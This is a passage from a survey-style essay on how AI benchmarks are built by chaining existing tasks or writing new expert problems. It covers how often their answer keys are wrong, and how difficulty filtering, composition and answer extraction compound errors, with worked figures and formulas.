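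Software projects offer natural chains of tasks, because developers fix one bug after another in the same code. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench turn individual fixes into tasks. The agent gets the bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to repair the code. The evaluator is a set of automatic tests, some of which must change from failing to passing while the others must keep passing.

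*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) puts such tasks back into sequence. It pools six existing benchmarks, sorts each project's bugs by date and looks for runs of bugs whose fixes apply cleanly on top of one another and touch some of the same files, functions or classes. It then replays the developers' own fixes in order and keeps a chain only if all the required tests pass at each step. This check is stronger than ChainWorld's because it shows that a known solution works all the way through the chain.

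They also dropped chains of two bugs as too short, and chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, couldn't solve more than half of the bugs when it started each one from correct code. This left 100 chains containing 304 bugs from 54 projects. The pipeline is automatic, so most of the human work is in the seeds, which are the bug reports, fixes and tests that developers had already written. But the pipeline can't produce long chains. Only three of the 100 have more than three bugs, because long runs of related bugs are rare in the source benchmarks.

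Jin and colleagues compared how often agents fixed each bug when starting from code with the developers' correct fixes for all the earlier bugs and when starting from code with the agent's own earlier changes. Across seven models and three ways of managing their working memory, agents fixed an average of 58.9% of bugs from the correct code and 36.5% from their own. The rate from their own code was almost the same, 36.9%, when they could keep the conversation from earlier bugs.

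The drop appears only after the first bug. When GPT-5.5 started each bug from correct code, it solved 61.2% of first bugs, 70.4% of second bugs and 75.9% of third bugs. When it continued from its own code, it solved 62.5%, 40.5% and 28.2%. The bugs were the same in both cases, so the drop can't be explained simply by later bugs being harder.

Jin and colleagues traced the causes of failures in runs where agents kept their full history. Of 663 failures on second and third bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same agent had solved when it started from correct code. Some of these would occur by chance, since an agent can solve a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. Where they could trace the failure to a single file, the agent had usually done too little earlier rather than too much. In one chain, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a script that reproduced a bug in a Python library but didn't fix the bug.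 The fix for the next bug then failed because the code it relied on was missing.

Sometimes the agent is less clearly at fault. In MONAI, a medical-imaging project, the developers changed five files to fix a bug, and the agent changed only the two that the bug report named. Tests for a later bug then failed because they needed the other changes. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that a valid solution to one stage may not fit a later stage built around the reference solution. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests have requirements that nobody could infer from the earlier bug reports. They think this explains only a small share of failures, but they don't give a count.

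The size of the drop is also uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The overall figures differ by 22 points, but when Jin and colleagues break the results down by source benchmark, the gaps are only 2 to 11 points. No average of those gaps can reach 22, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. In both sets of figures, agents do worse when they work from their own code.

The effect of earlier mistakes on later bugs barely shows under all-or-nothing scoring. Agents solved every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each bug from correct code, and in 17.0% when they started from their own earlier code. This is probably because a bad fix usually fails its own tests, so the chain has already failed before the bad fix can affect the next bug.

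### Larger pieces of a project's history

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses bigger units called milestones. Each milestone groups the code changes that together add one feature or complete one upgrade. The benchmark has 98 milestones from seven projects in five programming languages. Some milestones depend on others, so the benchmark unlocks each one only after the agent has submitted all those it depends on.

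The strongest models scored about 80% or more when they started each milestone from correct code, but the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38.03% when it had to build on its own work throughout. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

These scores are not pass rates. They combine recall, the share of required new tests that the agent gets to pass, with precision, which falls when the agent breaks tests that used to pass:

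precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a milestone requires 20 new tests to pass, and an agent gets 16 of them to pass but breaks 34 old ones. Its recall is 0.8, its precision is 17/51, or about 0.33, and its score is about 0.47. Milestones have more than 6,000 old tests on average, so an agent can lose most of its precision by breaking a tiny fraction of them. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, passed every test on only 13.37% of milestones.

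Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate while damage to existing features built up. *SWE-CI* (2026) tested 20 models on evolving codebases and also found that they struggled to avoid breaking working features.

People did much more of the work on SWE-Milestone than on ChainSWE. AI agents grouped the changes, worked out the dependencies and built the test environments, while human experts guided the main decisions about those environments. A language model drafted a specification for each milestone from the developers' code, and human annotators revised 71% of the milestones, most often to remove details that gave away the solution or the tests.

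The annotators also had a strong agent attempt each milestone separately, looked at the tests it failed and added any necessary information that it couldn't have worked out. After several rounds, the best models typically reached 80% to 90%. The high score from correct code is therefore partly due to how Deng and colleagues built the benchmark. They also ran whole sequences to find information that was missing only when an agent built on its own work, which should have removed some of the unfairness seen in the MONAI chain. ChainSWE has no such step. Even so, Peng and colleagues note that the gap between 80% and 38% doesn't show how much harder it is to build on one's own work than the separate scores would predict, because nobody has combined those scores into a prediction for the whole sequence.

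### Building tasks to fit, or keeping them apart

Another way to avoid conflicts between tasks is to create the tasks and their starting state together. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) does this in seven simulated businesses, including a logistics company and a factory. It starts with skills, which are written procedures for common jobs, and uses rules for each business to turn them into modules with specific inputs, outputs and conditions for completion. In the logistics company, for example, each freight movement needs a document from the previous one and produces the document for the next. The generator lengthens a task by adding modules and supplies the resources they need.

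A program then completes each task using the same tools as the agents, which proves that the task can be done. Liu and colleagues measure a task's size by the amount of text in the program's tool calls and the replies to them. On average across five models, agents met 90.4% of a task's goals on the smallest of the 1,050 tasks and 46.8% on the largest. The generator can produce new tasks indefinitely, but someone had to write the rules for all seven businesses. The method is therefore closer to generating problems from a program than to joining existing ones.

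The opposite solution is to share nothing between tasks. To make very long tasks for training a coding agent, *Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) puts five randomly chosen software tasks into one prompt, each with its own code and tests. The paper calls this "Multi-Task Chaining", but the tasks are only concatenated. No task needs the result of another, so combining them adds work but not depth.

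When each task has its own separate code, an agent can't damage one task while doing another, and almost any five tasks can be joined. Zhang and colleagues combined 15,000 tasks into 3,000 long ones this way. Adding the long tasks to their basic training method raised the agent's score from 22.7 to 24.9 on one software benchmark and from 51.3 to 54.8 on a set of command-line tasks. The benchmarks have only 17 and 89 tasks, so gains of this size are weak evidence that the long tasks helped.

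## How experts write and check test problems

Joining methods start from existing problems that have already been checked. Experts who create a new benchmark have to write and check the problems themselves, and audits published in 2026 show that they often make mistakes.

### From draft to release

Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, give an unusually full account of the process. Between November 2025 and January 2026, a team that included mathematics researchers and medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad wrote 607 problems meant to defeat leading models. The stages were:

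1. An author wrote a problem that had a single whole number as its answer and took at least three steps of reasoning.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.2 Thinking attempted it. The team rejected or revised problems that didn't make them fail.
3. The author supplied a full step-by-step solution.
4. A language model looked for ambiguous wording.
5. An expert reviewed the problem and either accepted it or sent it back for revision.
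6. An AI search agent looked for similar problems in public sources, and a person checked what it found.

None of these stages requires a second person to solve the problem without seeing the author's answer. A reviewer who reads a finished solution can easily accept its mistakes. For GPQA, other people did attempt the questions, so a wrong answer key would usually have led to a disagreement. When Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited two physics benchmarks in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, they used a quicker version of this check, asking reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the stored solution.

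In research subjects, even finding a suitable problem is difficult, because the author has to know an answer that nobody else has published. For the 50 theoretical physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for answers that were easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Some contributors sent unpublished results from their notes, but more often they altered a calculation from one of their recent papers. One contributor spent about a day reworking a problem about five-dimensional black holes in four dimensions. This is like changing the number of rows on the bus, except that an expert has to do the new calculation.

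The answer also has to be easy to mark. Physicists often give their results as formulas, which people can write in different ways, so Chandra and colleagues turned every answer into numbers. One problem originally asked for a formula for the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a solid. The final version gives a value for each quantity in the formula and asks for the rate at two axion masses. Two of the 50 prompts still did not specify a convention. The team noticed this only after the final runs and changed the answer key to accept each convention the models had used.

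*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI built its GDPval benchmark from tasks supplied by workers in 44 occupations, with 30 tasks per occupation. The tasks ask for the kind of product that a worker would give to a client or manager. Professional work rarely produces a single number, so the answer key can't be calculated, and the expert's main contribution is a realistic task.

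Finally, the makers decide how much of the benchmark to publish. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public, and the reported scores normally come from the private ones, which protects the scores against memorisation. However, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50 of them.

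Keeping answers secret also makes mistakes harder to find. The answer key to CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics challenges, is secret, so Ansari and colleagues could not check it directly. Their reviewers had to solve the problems themselves.

### How often the keys are wrong

Audits found fairly low error rates in older benchmarks. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh et al., 2026) cites published rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

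Harder benchmarks have done much worse in audits. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Ansari and colleagues audited HLE's physics questions and several other physics benchmarks, and Epoch AI audited its own benchmark, FrontierMath.

| Benchmark | Auditors | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 items | 668 sound as released, 1,143 repaired, 689 unresolved |
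| HLE, physics | Ansari and colleagues | The 98 of 202 text-only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed | 86 flawed |
| CMT-Benchmark (theory of solids and other condensed matter) | Ansari and colleagues | All 50 questions | 30 flawed |
| CritPt | Ansari and colleagues | 56 of 70 challenges | 21 flawed |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | The full set | Errors in 42% |

The 1,832 HLE items in the first row are those that reviewers either repaired (1,143) or left unresolved (689), and not all of them had wrong keys. Some repaired items had mistakes only in the worked solution, which is not used in marking. Reviewers could not settle the unresolved items, for example because experts disagreed or the answer depended on an unstated assumption.

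Zhai and colleagues had outside experts judge each question, answer and worked solution. Several models then attempted each item eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and the group that made the final decision chose between them or combined them.

One faulty item was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the target accepts the draft if both are the same model. In theory it always does, so the answer is exactly 1. The original key gave a number below 1 because of tiny numerical differences in how hardware runs the drafting and the checking.

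Some mistakes should have been easier to spot. An HLE question about the angles between stars asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). A cosine is never greater than 1, so this ratio can't be negative, but the answer key had −√2 instead of the correct 2 − √2. The author had derived the right formula but made an arithmetic error in the last line.

Corrections like these raised the scores of all the models Zhai and colleagues tested. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on the text-only items whose question or answer they changed. But models had helped check the items and suggest repairs, so part of the increase could come from revisions that brought the answer keys closer to the models' answers.

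Models did the first round of checking for FrontierMath. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people reviewed them, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Model rankings stayed similar, but all the scores rose, and Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the main set.

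Before the audit, the problems with these errors had just seemed hard. When GPT-5 was a leading model, Epoch AI pooled runs from it and many other models and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. Epoch AI guessed that even unlimited further runs would not raise the figure above 70%. Since only 58% of the problems later turned out to be error-free, many of the unsolved ones were probably faulty, although some models may have solved faulty problems too.

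Software benchmarks have the same trouble with their tests. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to fix problems in the original SWE-bench. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop using it. According to the website Useful Machines, the audit behind this decision found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) that the model o3 did not solve consistently. Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the audit didn't cover the tasks that o3 solved reliably. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but The Decoder reports that it withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too.

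### Why filtering for difficulty collects errors

Cabrera and colleagues kept only problems that current models failed, a common way to make a benchmark hard. But a model that solves a problem correctly will also appear to fail if the answer key is wrong, so this filter keeps problems with wrong keys and removes many with correct ones.

Suppose experts write 1,000 problems and 50 of them (5%) have wrong answer keys. A model solves 90% of the 950 problems with correct keys and never matches a wrong key, so it is marked wrong on 95 of those 950 and on all 50 with wrong keys. If the test maker keeps only these 145 problems, 34% of the keys in the new benchmark are wrong.

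In general, if e is the share of wrong keys at the start and a is the share of sound problems that the model solves, the share of wrong keys after filtering is:

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

The numerator is the problems with wrong keys, which all survive the filter, and the denominator adds the sound problems that the model fails. If e is 5%, filtering with a model that solves half of the sound problems leaves a benchmark with about 10% wrong keys, while filtering with a model that solves 99% of them leaves one with 84%. If writers keep making mistakes at the same rate, the benchmark will therefore get worse as the filtering model improves.

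Models sometimes match a flawed key. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 14% on the uncorrected HLE items, though some of those items had a correct key and a badly written question. If the model in the example matched 15% of the wrong keys, the share of wrong keys after filtering would fall only from 34% to 31%.

Even if reviewers remove four out of every five problems with wrong answer keys after filtering, 10 of the remaining 105 problems still have wrong keys. That is 9.5%, almost twice the share before filtering.

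The 607 problems were filtered and then reviewed, but later results suggest that most of their answer keys are right. Cabrera and colleagues ran five models on each problem, five times each. On 517 problems (85%), some attempts matched the key and others didn't. A model and an author can make the same mistake, but they will rarely arrive at the same wrong whole number by chance. Most of the wrong keys should therefore be among the other 90 problems, which would put the error rate at no more than about 15%.

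HLE is a severe example of this problem. It excluded questions that leading models of the time could answer, and Ansari and colleagues in effect filtered its physics questions again by giving GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of the 202 text-only ones. They reviewed the 98 that the model never got right and found that 86 were flawed. In four others, the automatic marking had rejected a correct answer, and the model was at fault in only the remaining eight.

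GPT-5.6-Sol solved about 90% of the questions that remained after the flawed ones were removed, the same rate as the model in the example. But flawed questions made up 88% of its failures, compared with 34% in the example, because the 86 alone were 43% of the 202 questions, far more than the 5% that were flawed in the example.

These counts depend on difficult judgements. The reviewers were physics PhD students, who saw a preliminary review written by AI. Two of them reviewed 84 of the 98 questions, and they disagreed on 24. In 13 of those cases, one blamed the question and the other blamed the model. A third review settled each disagreement.

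GPT-5.6-Sol's average on the HLE physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit, but this doesn't confirm that the reviewers were right, either. Removing any 86 questions that a model always fails would raise a score of 47.3% to about 82%, even if nothing were wrong with them. The rise on CMT-Benchmark, from 61.0% to 87.2%, is better evidence because the reviewers checked every question, repaired 29 and removed only one.

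Auditors can find errors more easily by checking the questions that models miss, because errors are concentrated there. Islam and colleagues used AI models to write multiple-choice questions from textbooks, working out the steps of each solution before the question. Experts then solved a random tenth of each benchmark and a set of questions that at least one of two strong models had missed. In the random samples, they found errors in 3% of the machine learning questions and none in two finance benchmarks. One expert per field checked the questions, so these rates are uncertain, but they suggest that questions written by people don't always have more reliable answer keys than those written by AI.

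### When a model corrects the experts

Chandra and colleagues asked contributors for the hardest problems they could supply, but kept those that AI agents could solve because they wanted the set to represent real research calculations.

With web search and other tools, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. At first it seemed to have missed several more, but when the team went back to the experts, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. The model's answer matched the corrected solution in every case.

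The only problem GPT-6 Astra failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other model solved it either, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the solution involves some play on the terms in the prompt. If they had kept only the problems GPT-6 Astra appeared to fail, they would have had only this one and the ones the experts had got wrong. The unfiltered set is nearly useless for measuring further progress by that model, but it still separates weaker models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 problems and GLM 5.3 solved 21.

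This kind of check finds an error only if the model and the expert disagree. Some contributors used AI tools to help solve their problems, which makes it more likely that an expert and a model would make the same mistake.

Other benchmark makers now use models for most of the writing and people for the final check. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes ArXivMath, which takes its questions from new mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra reads the abstracts and discards about 95% of the papers. It then reads the full text of the rest, writes a question whose answer is a result in the paper, and checks that the question is complete and doesn't give the answer away. A human reviewer corrects or rejects any flawed questions that remain, and the team fixes errors it finds after release. The answers still come from experts, because mathematicians proved the results in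 the papers.

### What reviewers judge

A program can check the answer to a question such as 809 − 805, but not whether the question is worth asking. For GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output, and chose the occupations in each that earn the most in total. Workers then supplied the tasks. Wan and colleagues used a language model to generate their own work-related questions at a small fraction of the cost. They consider the published GDPval tasks better, because those tasks are closer to what workers produce and test skills such as using tools and searching the web.

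Experts do not always agree on which problems are worth including. An editorial board of mathematicians helped Epoch AI choose the unsolved problems for another of its benchmarks. One member, Thomas Bloom, says in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that every mathematician will look at some of them and think "why on earth did they include that?"

Reviewers also notice when a question has more than one reasonable reading. One CritPt challenge asks for the lowest energy of a standard model of interacting spins, with the strength of each interaction set to 1. Physicists have two common conventions for writing spins, which differ by a factor of two, and each interaction multiplies two spins, so the two possible energies differ by a factor of four. The calculation can be correct under either convention, so only someone who knows both will see that the question has to specify one. The reviewer added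 the full equation. Language models can now find many such gaps, as the FrontierMath audit showed, but Epoch AI still had people decide which flags were valid.

Experts are less reliable judges of coverage, meaning how well a benchmark represents its subject. GDPval covers 44 occupations, fewer than 5% of those in the US. Chandra and colleagues say their choice of problems partly reflects whom the organisers knew, and that some fields have few hard calculations whose answers are easy to check. Their set has seven problems on quantum field theory and two on particle physics.

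A program can cover a subject more evenly if it has a good list of topics. Wan and colleagues generated questions for all 1,016 occupations in a US government database, and Islam and colleagues worked through textbooks chapter by chapter. But people compiled the database, and experts chose the textbooks and decided which sections mattered. Composing existing problems can't cover topics that are missing from the seed problems.

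## Whether the answer to a composed item is right

A model can solve every part of a composed item and still be marked wrong. A seed problem may have a wrong answer key, joining the problems may have introduced an error into a question, or the marking program may have parsed the reply incorrectly. Each error is unlikely for a single problem, but the chance of at least one grows with the length of the chain.

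### Wrong keys in the seeds

Suppose a share e of the seed problems have wrong keys, and a test maker picks k seeds at random. Each key is right with probability 1 − e, so all k are right with probability (1 − e)^k. The chance that at least one is wrong is therefore:

1 − (1 − e)^k

Published audits put e at about 5% for GSM8K. At that rate, more than half of all chains of 16 contain a wrong key.

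| Problems in the chain | Chains with a wrong key, e = 5% | Chains with a wrong key, e = 1% | Answers a perfect solver gets credit for, e = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2% | 93% |
| 4 | 19% | 4% | 88% |
| 8 | 34% | 8% | 80% |
| 16 | 56% | 15% | 66% |

Under all-or-nothing scoring, even a perfect solver fails every chain that contains a problem with a wrong answer key, so it would score 44% on chains of 16. The score would be the same whether or not the problems depend on each other.

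The dependence matters if the tester marks each answer separately, as in the last column. Suppose the stored answer to the bus problem (12 rows of 4 seats) were 46 instead of 48. The test maker would hide the 60 rolls in the bakery problem by writing "A baker has 14 more rolls than the bus has seats." A solver who correctly counts 48 seats gets 62 rolls, which fill ten and a third bags of six, and loses both marks. If the prompt had contained the two original problems unchanged, the solver would have lost only the mark for the bus problem.

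In an answer-preserving chain, a perfect solver gets credit for answer number i only if the first i keys are all correct, which has probability (1 − e)^i. Over a chain of 16, the solver gets credit for an average of 66% of the answers, compared with 95% for concatenation at any length. Answer-changing chains have the same weakness, because the program recalculates the later answer from the wrong stored value.

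A wrong key can also reward a model for giving up a correct answer. In the competition chain from *R-HORIZON*, the stored answer to the problem about Aya's walk is 204. If the true answer were 205, a correct solver would next look for a sphere around boxes with a surface area of 55, and that problem has no answer of the kind it asks for. A model might notice this, find that a surface area of 54 works, and change its earlier answer to 204.

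The formula assumes that wrong keys are spread randomly over the chains, but they often share a cause. According to *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), many GSM8K keys treat a constant percentage change as a constant amount. A car worth €10,000 that loses 10% of its value each year is worth €8,100 after two years, but a key with this mistake would give €8,000. The shared cause makes no difference if the test maker draws seeds at random. But if the test maker groups seeds by topic, the faulty ones tend to land in the same chains and so spoil fewer chains than the formula predicts.

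Expert-written benchmarks can have error rates as high as composed ones. A chain of ten seed problems with GSM8K's error rate would contain a wrong answer key 40% of the time, and Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems.

Errors in chains are much easier to repair, however, than errors in an expert-written benchmark, whose makers have to correct each faulty item separately. *R-HORIZON* builds its 500 MATH500 chains from 257 seed problems. If 5% of those seeds, or about 13, had wrong answer keys, they would spoil about 280 of the 500 chains when each chain has 16 problems. Correcting the 13 keys would repair all 280, along with any chains built later from the same seeds.

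This reply is good only if the cleaning is very thorough. For 95% of chains of 16 to be free of wrong keys, e has to be below about 0.3%, which is less than one wrong key among 257 seeds. An audit that found four out of every five errors would reduce e from 5% to 1% and still leave 15% of these chains with a wrong key. With the same audit, 4% of chains of four would have one.

People could feasibly check every seed. The experts who inspected new benchmarks for Islam and colleagues took about 24 minutes per problem, and at that pace 257 seeds would take about 100 hours. Models can help by flagging the most likely errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) ranks items by how suspicious their answer keys look, based on which models in a panel answered each item correctly. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled. But many errors could still remain further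 down the list, and long chains require removing almost all of them.

### Questions that joining breaks

Answer-changing chaining can make a question invalid even if every seed is sound. Suppose the second problem asks for the sides of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 and an area of 24. The sides are 4 and 6. If the first problem's answer, 30, replaces the area, the question has no solution, because a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 has an area of at most 25.

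Some faults are harder to detect because the calculation still works. Take the problem "Tom works 5 days a week, 8 hours a day. How many hours does he work in a week?" If the answer to the first problem is 9 and it replaces the 5, Tom works nine days a week and the new answer is 72. A check on the answer's size and type would probably accept this, because 72 is a positive whole number not far from the original 40. Another problem might say that a class of 20 has 12 girls and 8 boys, and ask how many pencils the girls need. Changing the 12 to 15 contradicts the rest of the sentence, but a program that only multiplies the number of girls by the pencils per girl would still run.

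To find such questions in Compositional GSM, Hosseini and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro produce 16 candidate solutions to each altered question. They checked by hand the questions on which fewer than four of the 16 solutions matched the answer from the code, and rewrote those that weren't logical. They edited about 25% of questions, so the substitution often needed manual correction even for school arithmetic.

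A check like this can also flag questions that are sound but hard. A model with a 50% chance of solving a sound question on each attempt will get fewer than four of 16 attempts right only about 1% of the time. That probability rises to 60% at a pass rate of 20%, and to 93% at a pass rate of 10%.

This was probably not much of a problem for Compositional GSM. Even the cheaper versions of the two models solved more than 90% of the original GSM8K problems, so a question they got wrong 13 times out of 16 was very likely faulty. Hosseini and colleagues also looked at the questions before changing them. With research-level seed problems, the same threshold would flag a large share of the sound questions, and a test maker who automatically deleted every flagged question would lose the ones most likely to distinguish between strong models.

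Benchmarks differ widely in how many of the questions that models miss are sound. Islam and colleagues had experts inspect 88 problems that at least one of two strong models had missed, and the experts found wrong answer keys in only two. By contrast, most of GPT-5.6-Sol's failures on HLE's physics questions were due to flaws in the questions themselves.

Some questions with a correct key still can't be answered. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Two of the 73 questions had wrong keys. The others that almost every model missed were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question that the model couldn't see. Deleting all of them would have removed the hard questions too. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images, had human reviewers check the 147 candidate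 questions that all four of its screening models failed, because such questions could be difficult, ambiguous or invalid.

In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) automatically delete the hardest 5% of items from their benchmark, which tests how well models judge conversations. Each item is a pair of conversations, one of which contains a deliberate flaw, and the model has to find it. They delete the hardest pairs because 17 of the 120 pairs they checked by hand had ambiguous or wrong labels, and most of those 17 were among the hardest. They acknowledge that the hardest pairs also reveal the most about strong models.

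Restoring the hardest pairs, which had been deleted, barely changed the ranking of 21 models and left the top ten in the same order. But those models differed widely in ability, and on a nearly saturated benchmark the hardest few percent of items may be the only ones that separate the top models.

Composition can avoid this problem because a test maker can check the parts separately. Hosseini and colleagues asked for solutions to each altered second question on its own, with the number filled in. If strong models' answers reliably match the key for each part, the test maker has good reason to trust all the keys in a chain, even if no model can solve the whole chain. An expert-written problem that no model can solve usually can't be checked this way, and neither can a composed one if its seeds are too hard for models.

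The links between problems need a separate check. In an answer-preserving chain this is easy, because a program can insert the stored answers, do the subtractions and confirm that the results match the original numbers. The questions are then the same as the seeds, so they can't contain an impossible quantity, such as a nine-day week, unless a seed already did.

Links that a language model writes are much less reliable. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) generates questions by combining facts from databases with a calculation. A question might describe a mountain without naming it and ask for the air pressure at the summit. A program calculates the answer before a language model writes the question, then runs the calculation again afterward to confirm it. Even so, experts found faults in 86 of 354 questions.

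Wrong or outdated database entries accounted for 30 of the faults, which are much like wrong answer keys in seed problems. The other 56, or 16% of all the questions, came from the joining. Some descriptions fitted more than one thing, and some contained connections the model had made up. One question wrongly stated that the Nufenen Pass, in Switzerland, borders the Uri Alps. The model had merged two facts from the database, that the pass lies in the Lepontine Alps and that the Lepontine Alps border the Uri Alps.

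The 16% figure probably overstates how often joining introduces a fault, because Lee and colleagues had already removed questions that their own model could answer. This kind of filter concentrates faults in the remaining questions, as it does in expert-written benchmarks. These faults are also hard to agree on. Two annotators who independently judged the same 159 questions agreed on 76% of them, and most of their disagreements were about ambiguity or invented connections.

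For comparison, the workers who checked the linked names in MuSiQue rejected about 8% of the combinations. When computer tasks are joined, a later task can also undo something that an earlier task's evaluator checks for. Linking whole numbers by subtraction is the least error-prone of all the methods.

### Replies that the marking misreads

Even when the questions and answer keys are right, the marking program can misread the model's reply. For a chain of 16 problems, it has to find 16 answers and match each to the right problem. Under all-or-nothing scoring, misreading one correct answer fails the whole chain, so these errors compound in the same way as wrong keys.

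*R-HORIZON* compared two ways of grading one small model's replies: searching for boxed answers and using GPT-4.1 as a grader. The two methods agreed less as items combined more problems, and most of the fall came after four problems.

| Problems in the chain | Agreement between the two methods |
|---|---|
| 2 | 96.83% |
| 4 | 96.41% |
| 8 | 93.77% |
| 16 | 91.04% |

These figures probably measure agreement on the extracted answers, not on the verdicts for whole chains. The model solved none of the chains of 16, so if the figures measured agreement on verdicts, both methods would have marked almost every chain wrong and agreed nearly 100% of the time.

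If the 91.04% refers to single answers and the disagreements are independent of one another, the two methods would agree on all 16 answers in 22% of replies. The true figure is probably much higher, because a model that stops using boxes is likely to omit them for several answers in the same reply.

Measuring how often two automatic methods agree doesn't show which is right when they differ. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends testing the extraction method on a hand-labelled sample that includes replies with intermediate numbers and several boxed answers, both of which are common in replies to chains.

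Extraction errors are rare when models box their answers. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared simple extraction rules with a language-model judge on questions with whole-number answers. The rules and the judge disagreed on only 20 of the 44,982 replies that contained a boxed answer or nothing but the answer. At that rate, extraction errors would affect about 0.7% of chains of 16.

Almost all the other disagreements, 463 out of 483, came from cruder rules for replies without a clear final answer. These rules search for a phrase such as "the answer is" or take a number from the last line, and they often pick up an intermediate result instead. The tester needed them for 46% of replies when the models reasoned at length and 26% when they didn't. Chains make such mistakes more likely because they produce long replies in which the answer to one problem is an intermediate result for the next.

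This problem can also affect ordinary GSM8K scores. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* describes a grader that takes the last number in a reply as the answer. If a model correctly calculated that James writes 1,040 pages a year but ended its reply with "which is 20 pages a week for 52 weeks", the grader would record 52 as the answer.

Marking errors are easier to fix than wrong answer keys, because a tester who has kept the model's replies can run a better extraction program on them without changing the benchmark. The tester could also ask the model to restate its answers in the right format, but would then need to make sure the model didn't use the extra turn to correct its work.

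### Comparison with newly generated problems

The benchmarks that Islam and colleagues built from textbooks give an idea of the error rate that composition has to match, although AI agents generated new problems for them instead of joining existing ones. A random sample of 100 machine learning problems had a 3% error rate, and samples of 80 and 22 finance problems had no errors.

The samples are too small to estimate error rates precisely. Three errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 8%, and a benchmark with wrong answer keys for 12% of its items could still show no errors in a sample of 22.

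The method is somewhat like chaining, because each step of a solution feeds into the next. One AI agent lays out the steps, and a second agent, based on another company's model, checks that each step is valid and that the stored answer follows. Checking a solution this way is easier than solving the problem from scratch. It also covers every step leading to the answer, whereas a test maker who joins existing problems usually accepts each stored answer without checking it.

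Chains of two can match the 3% error rate only if no more than about 1.5% of the seeds have wrong keys, even with perfect joining and marking. The limit is about 0.6% for chains of five and about 0.2% for chains of 16. Seeds with GSM8K's original error rate are too unreliable even for pairs. Short chains could plausibly match the 3% rate if the seeds are carefully cleaned and a program can check the links.

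## What a lower score on composed items shows

Even if every answer key is right, a model will usually score lower on chains than on single problems, because it has more chances to fail. This drop alone doesn't show a new weakness. Suppose an agent succeeds at each of four separate repairs 80% of the time. If success at one repair doesn't affect the others, the agent will complete all four in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of its attempts, which is about half its success rate on a single repair.

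Composed items therefore measure something that their seeds don't only if models score differently on them from what their results on the seeds predict.

### Comparing the score with a prediction

The simplest prediction is the product baseline, which multiplies the model's pass rates on the parts. *R-HORIZON* calculates it for each chain of n problems, where p₁ is the pass rate on the first problem alone, and so on:

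expected score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Hosseini and colleagues use the same idea for pairs of school problems. They call a model's score on the first problems S₁, its score on the altered second problems S₂ and its score on the pairs S_comp. The reasoning gap is:

S_comp − S₁ × S₂

A model that scores 90% on each set should solve 81% of the pairs. If it solves 60%, its reasoning gap is −21 percentage points.

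Differences in points are hard to compare across chains of different lengths. A shortfall of five points is minor if the expected score is 80%, but if the expected score is 6%, the model is succeeding only a sixth as often as it should. Peng and colleagues use a ratio instead, the horizon residual:

ln(expected success / observed success)

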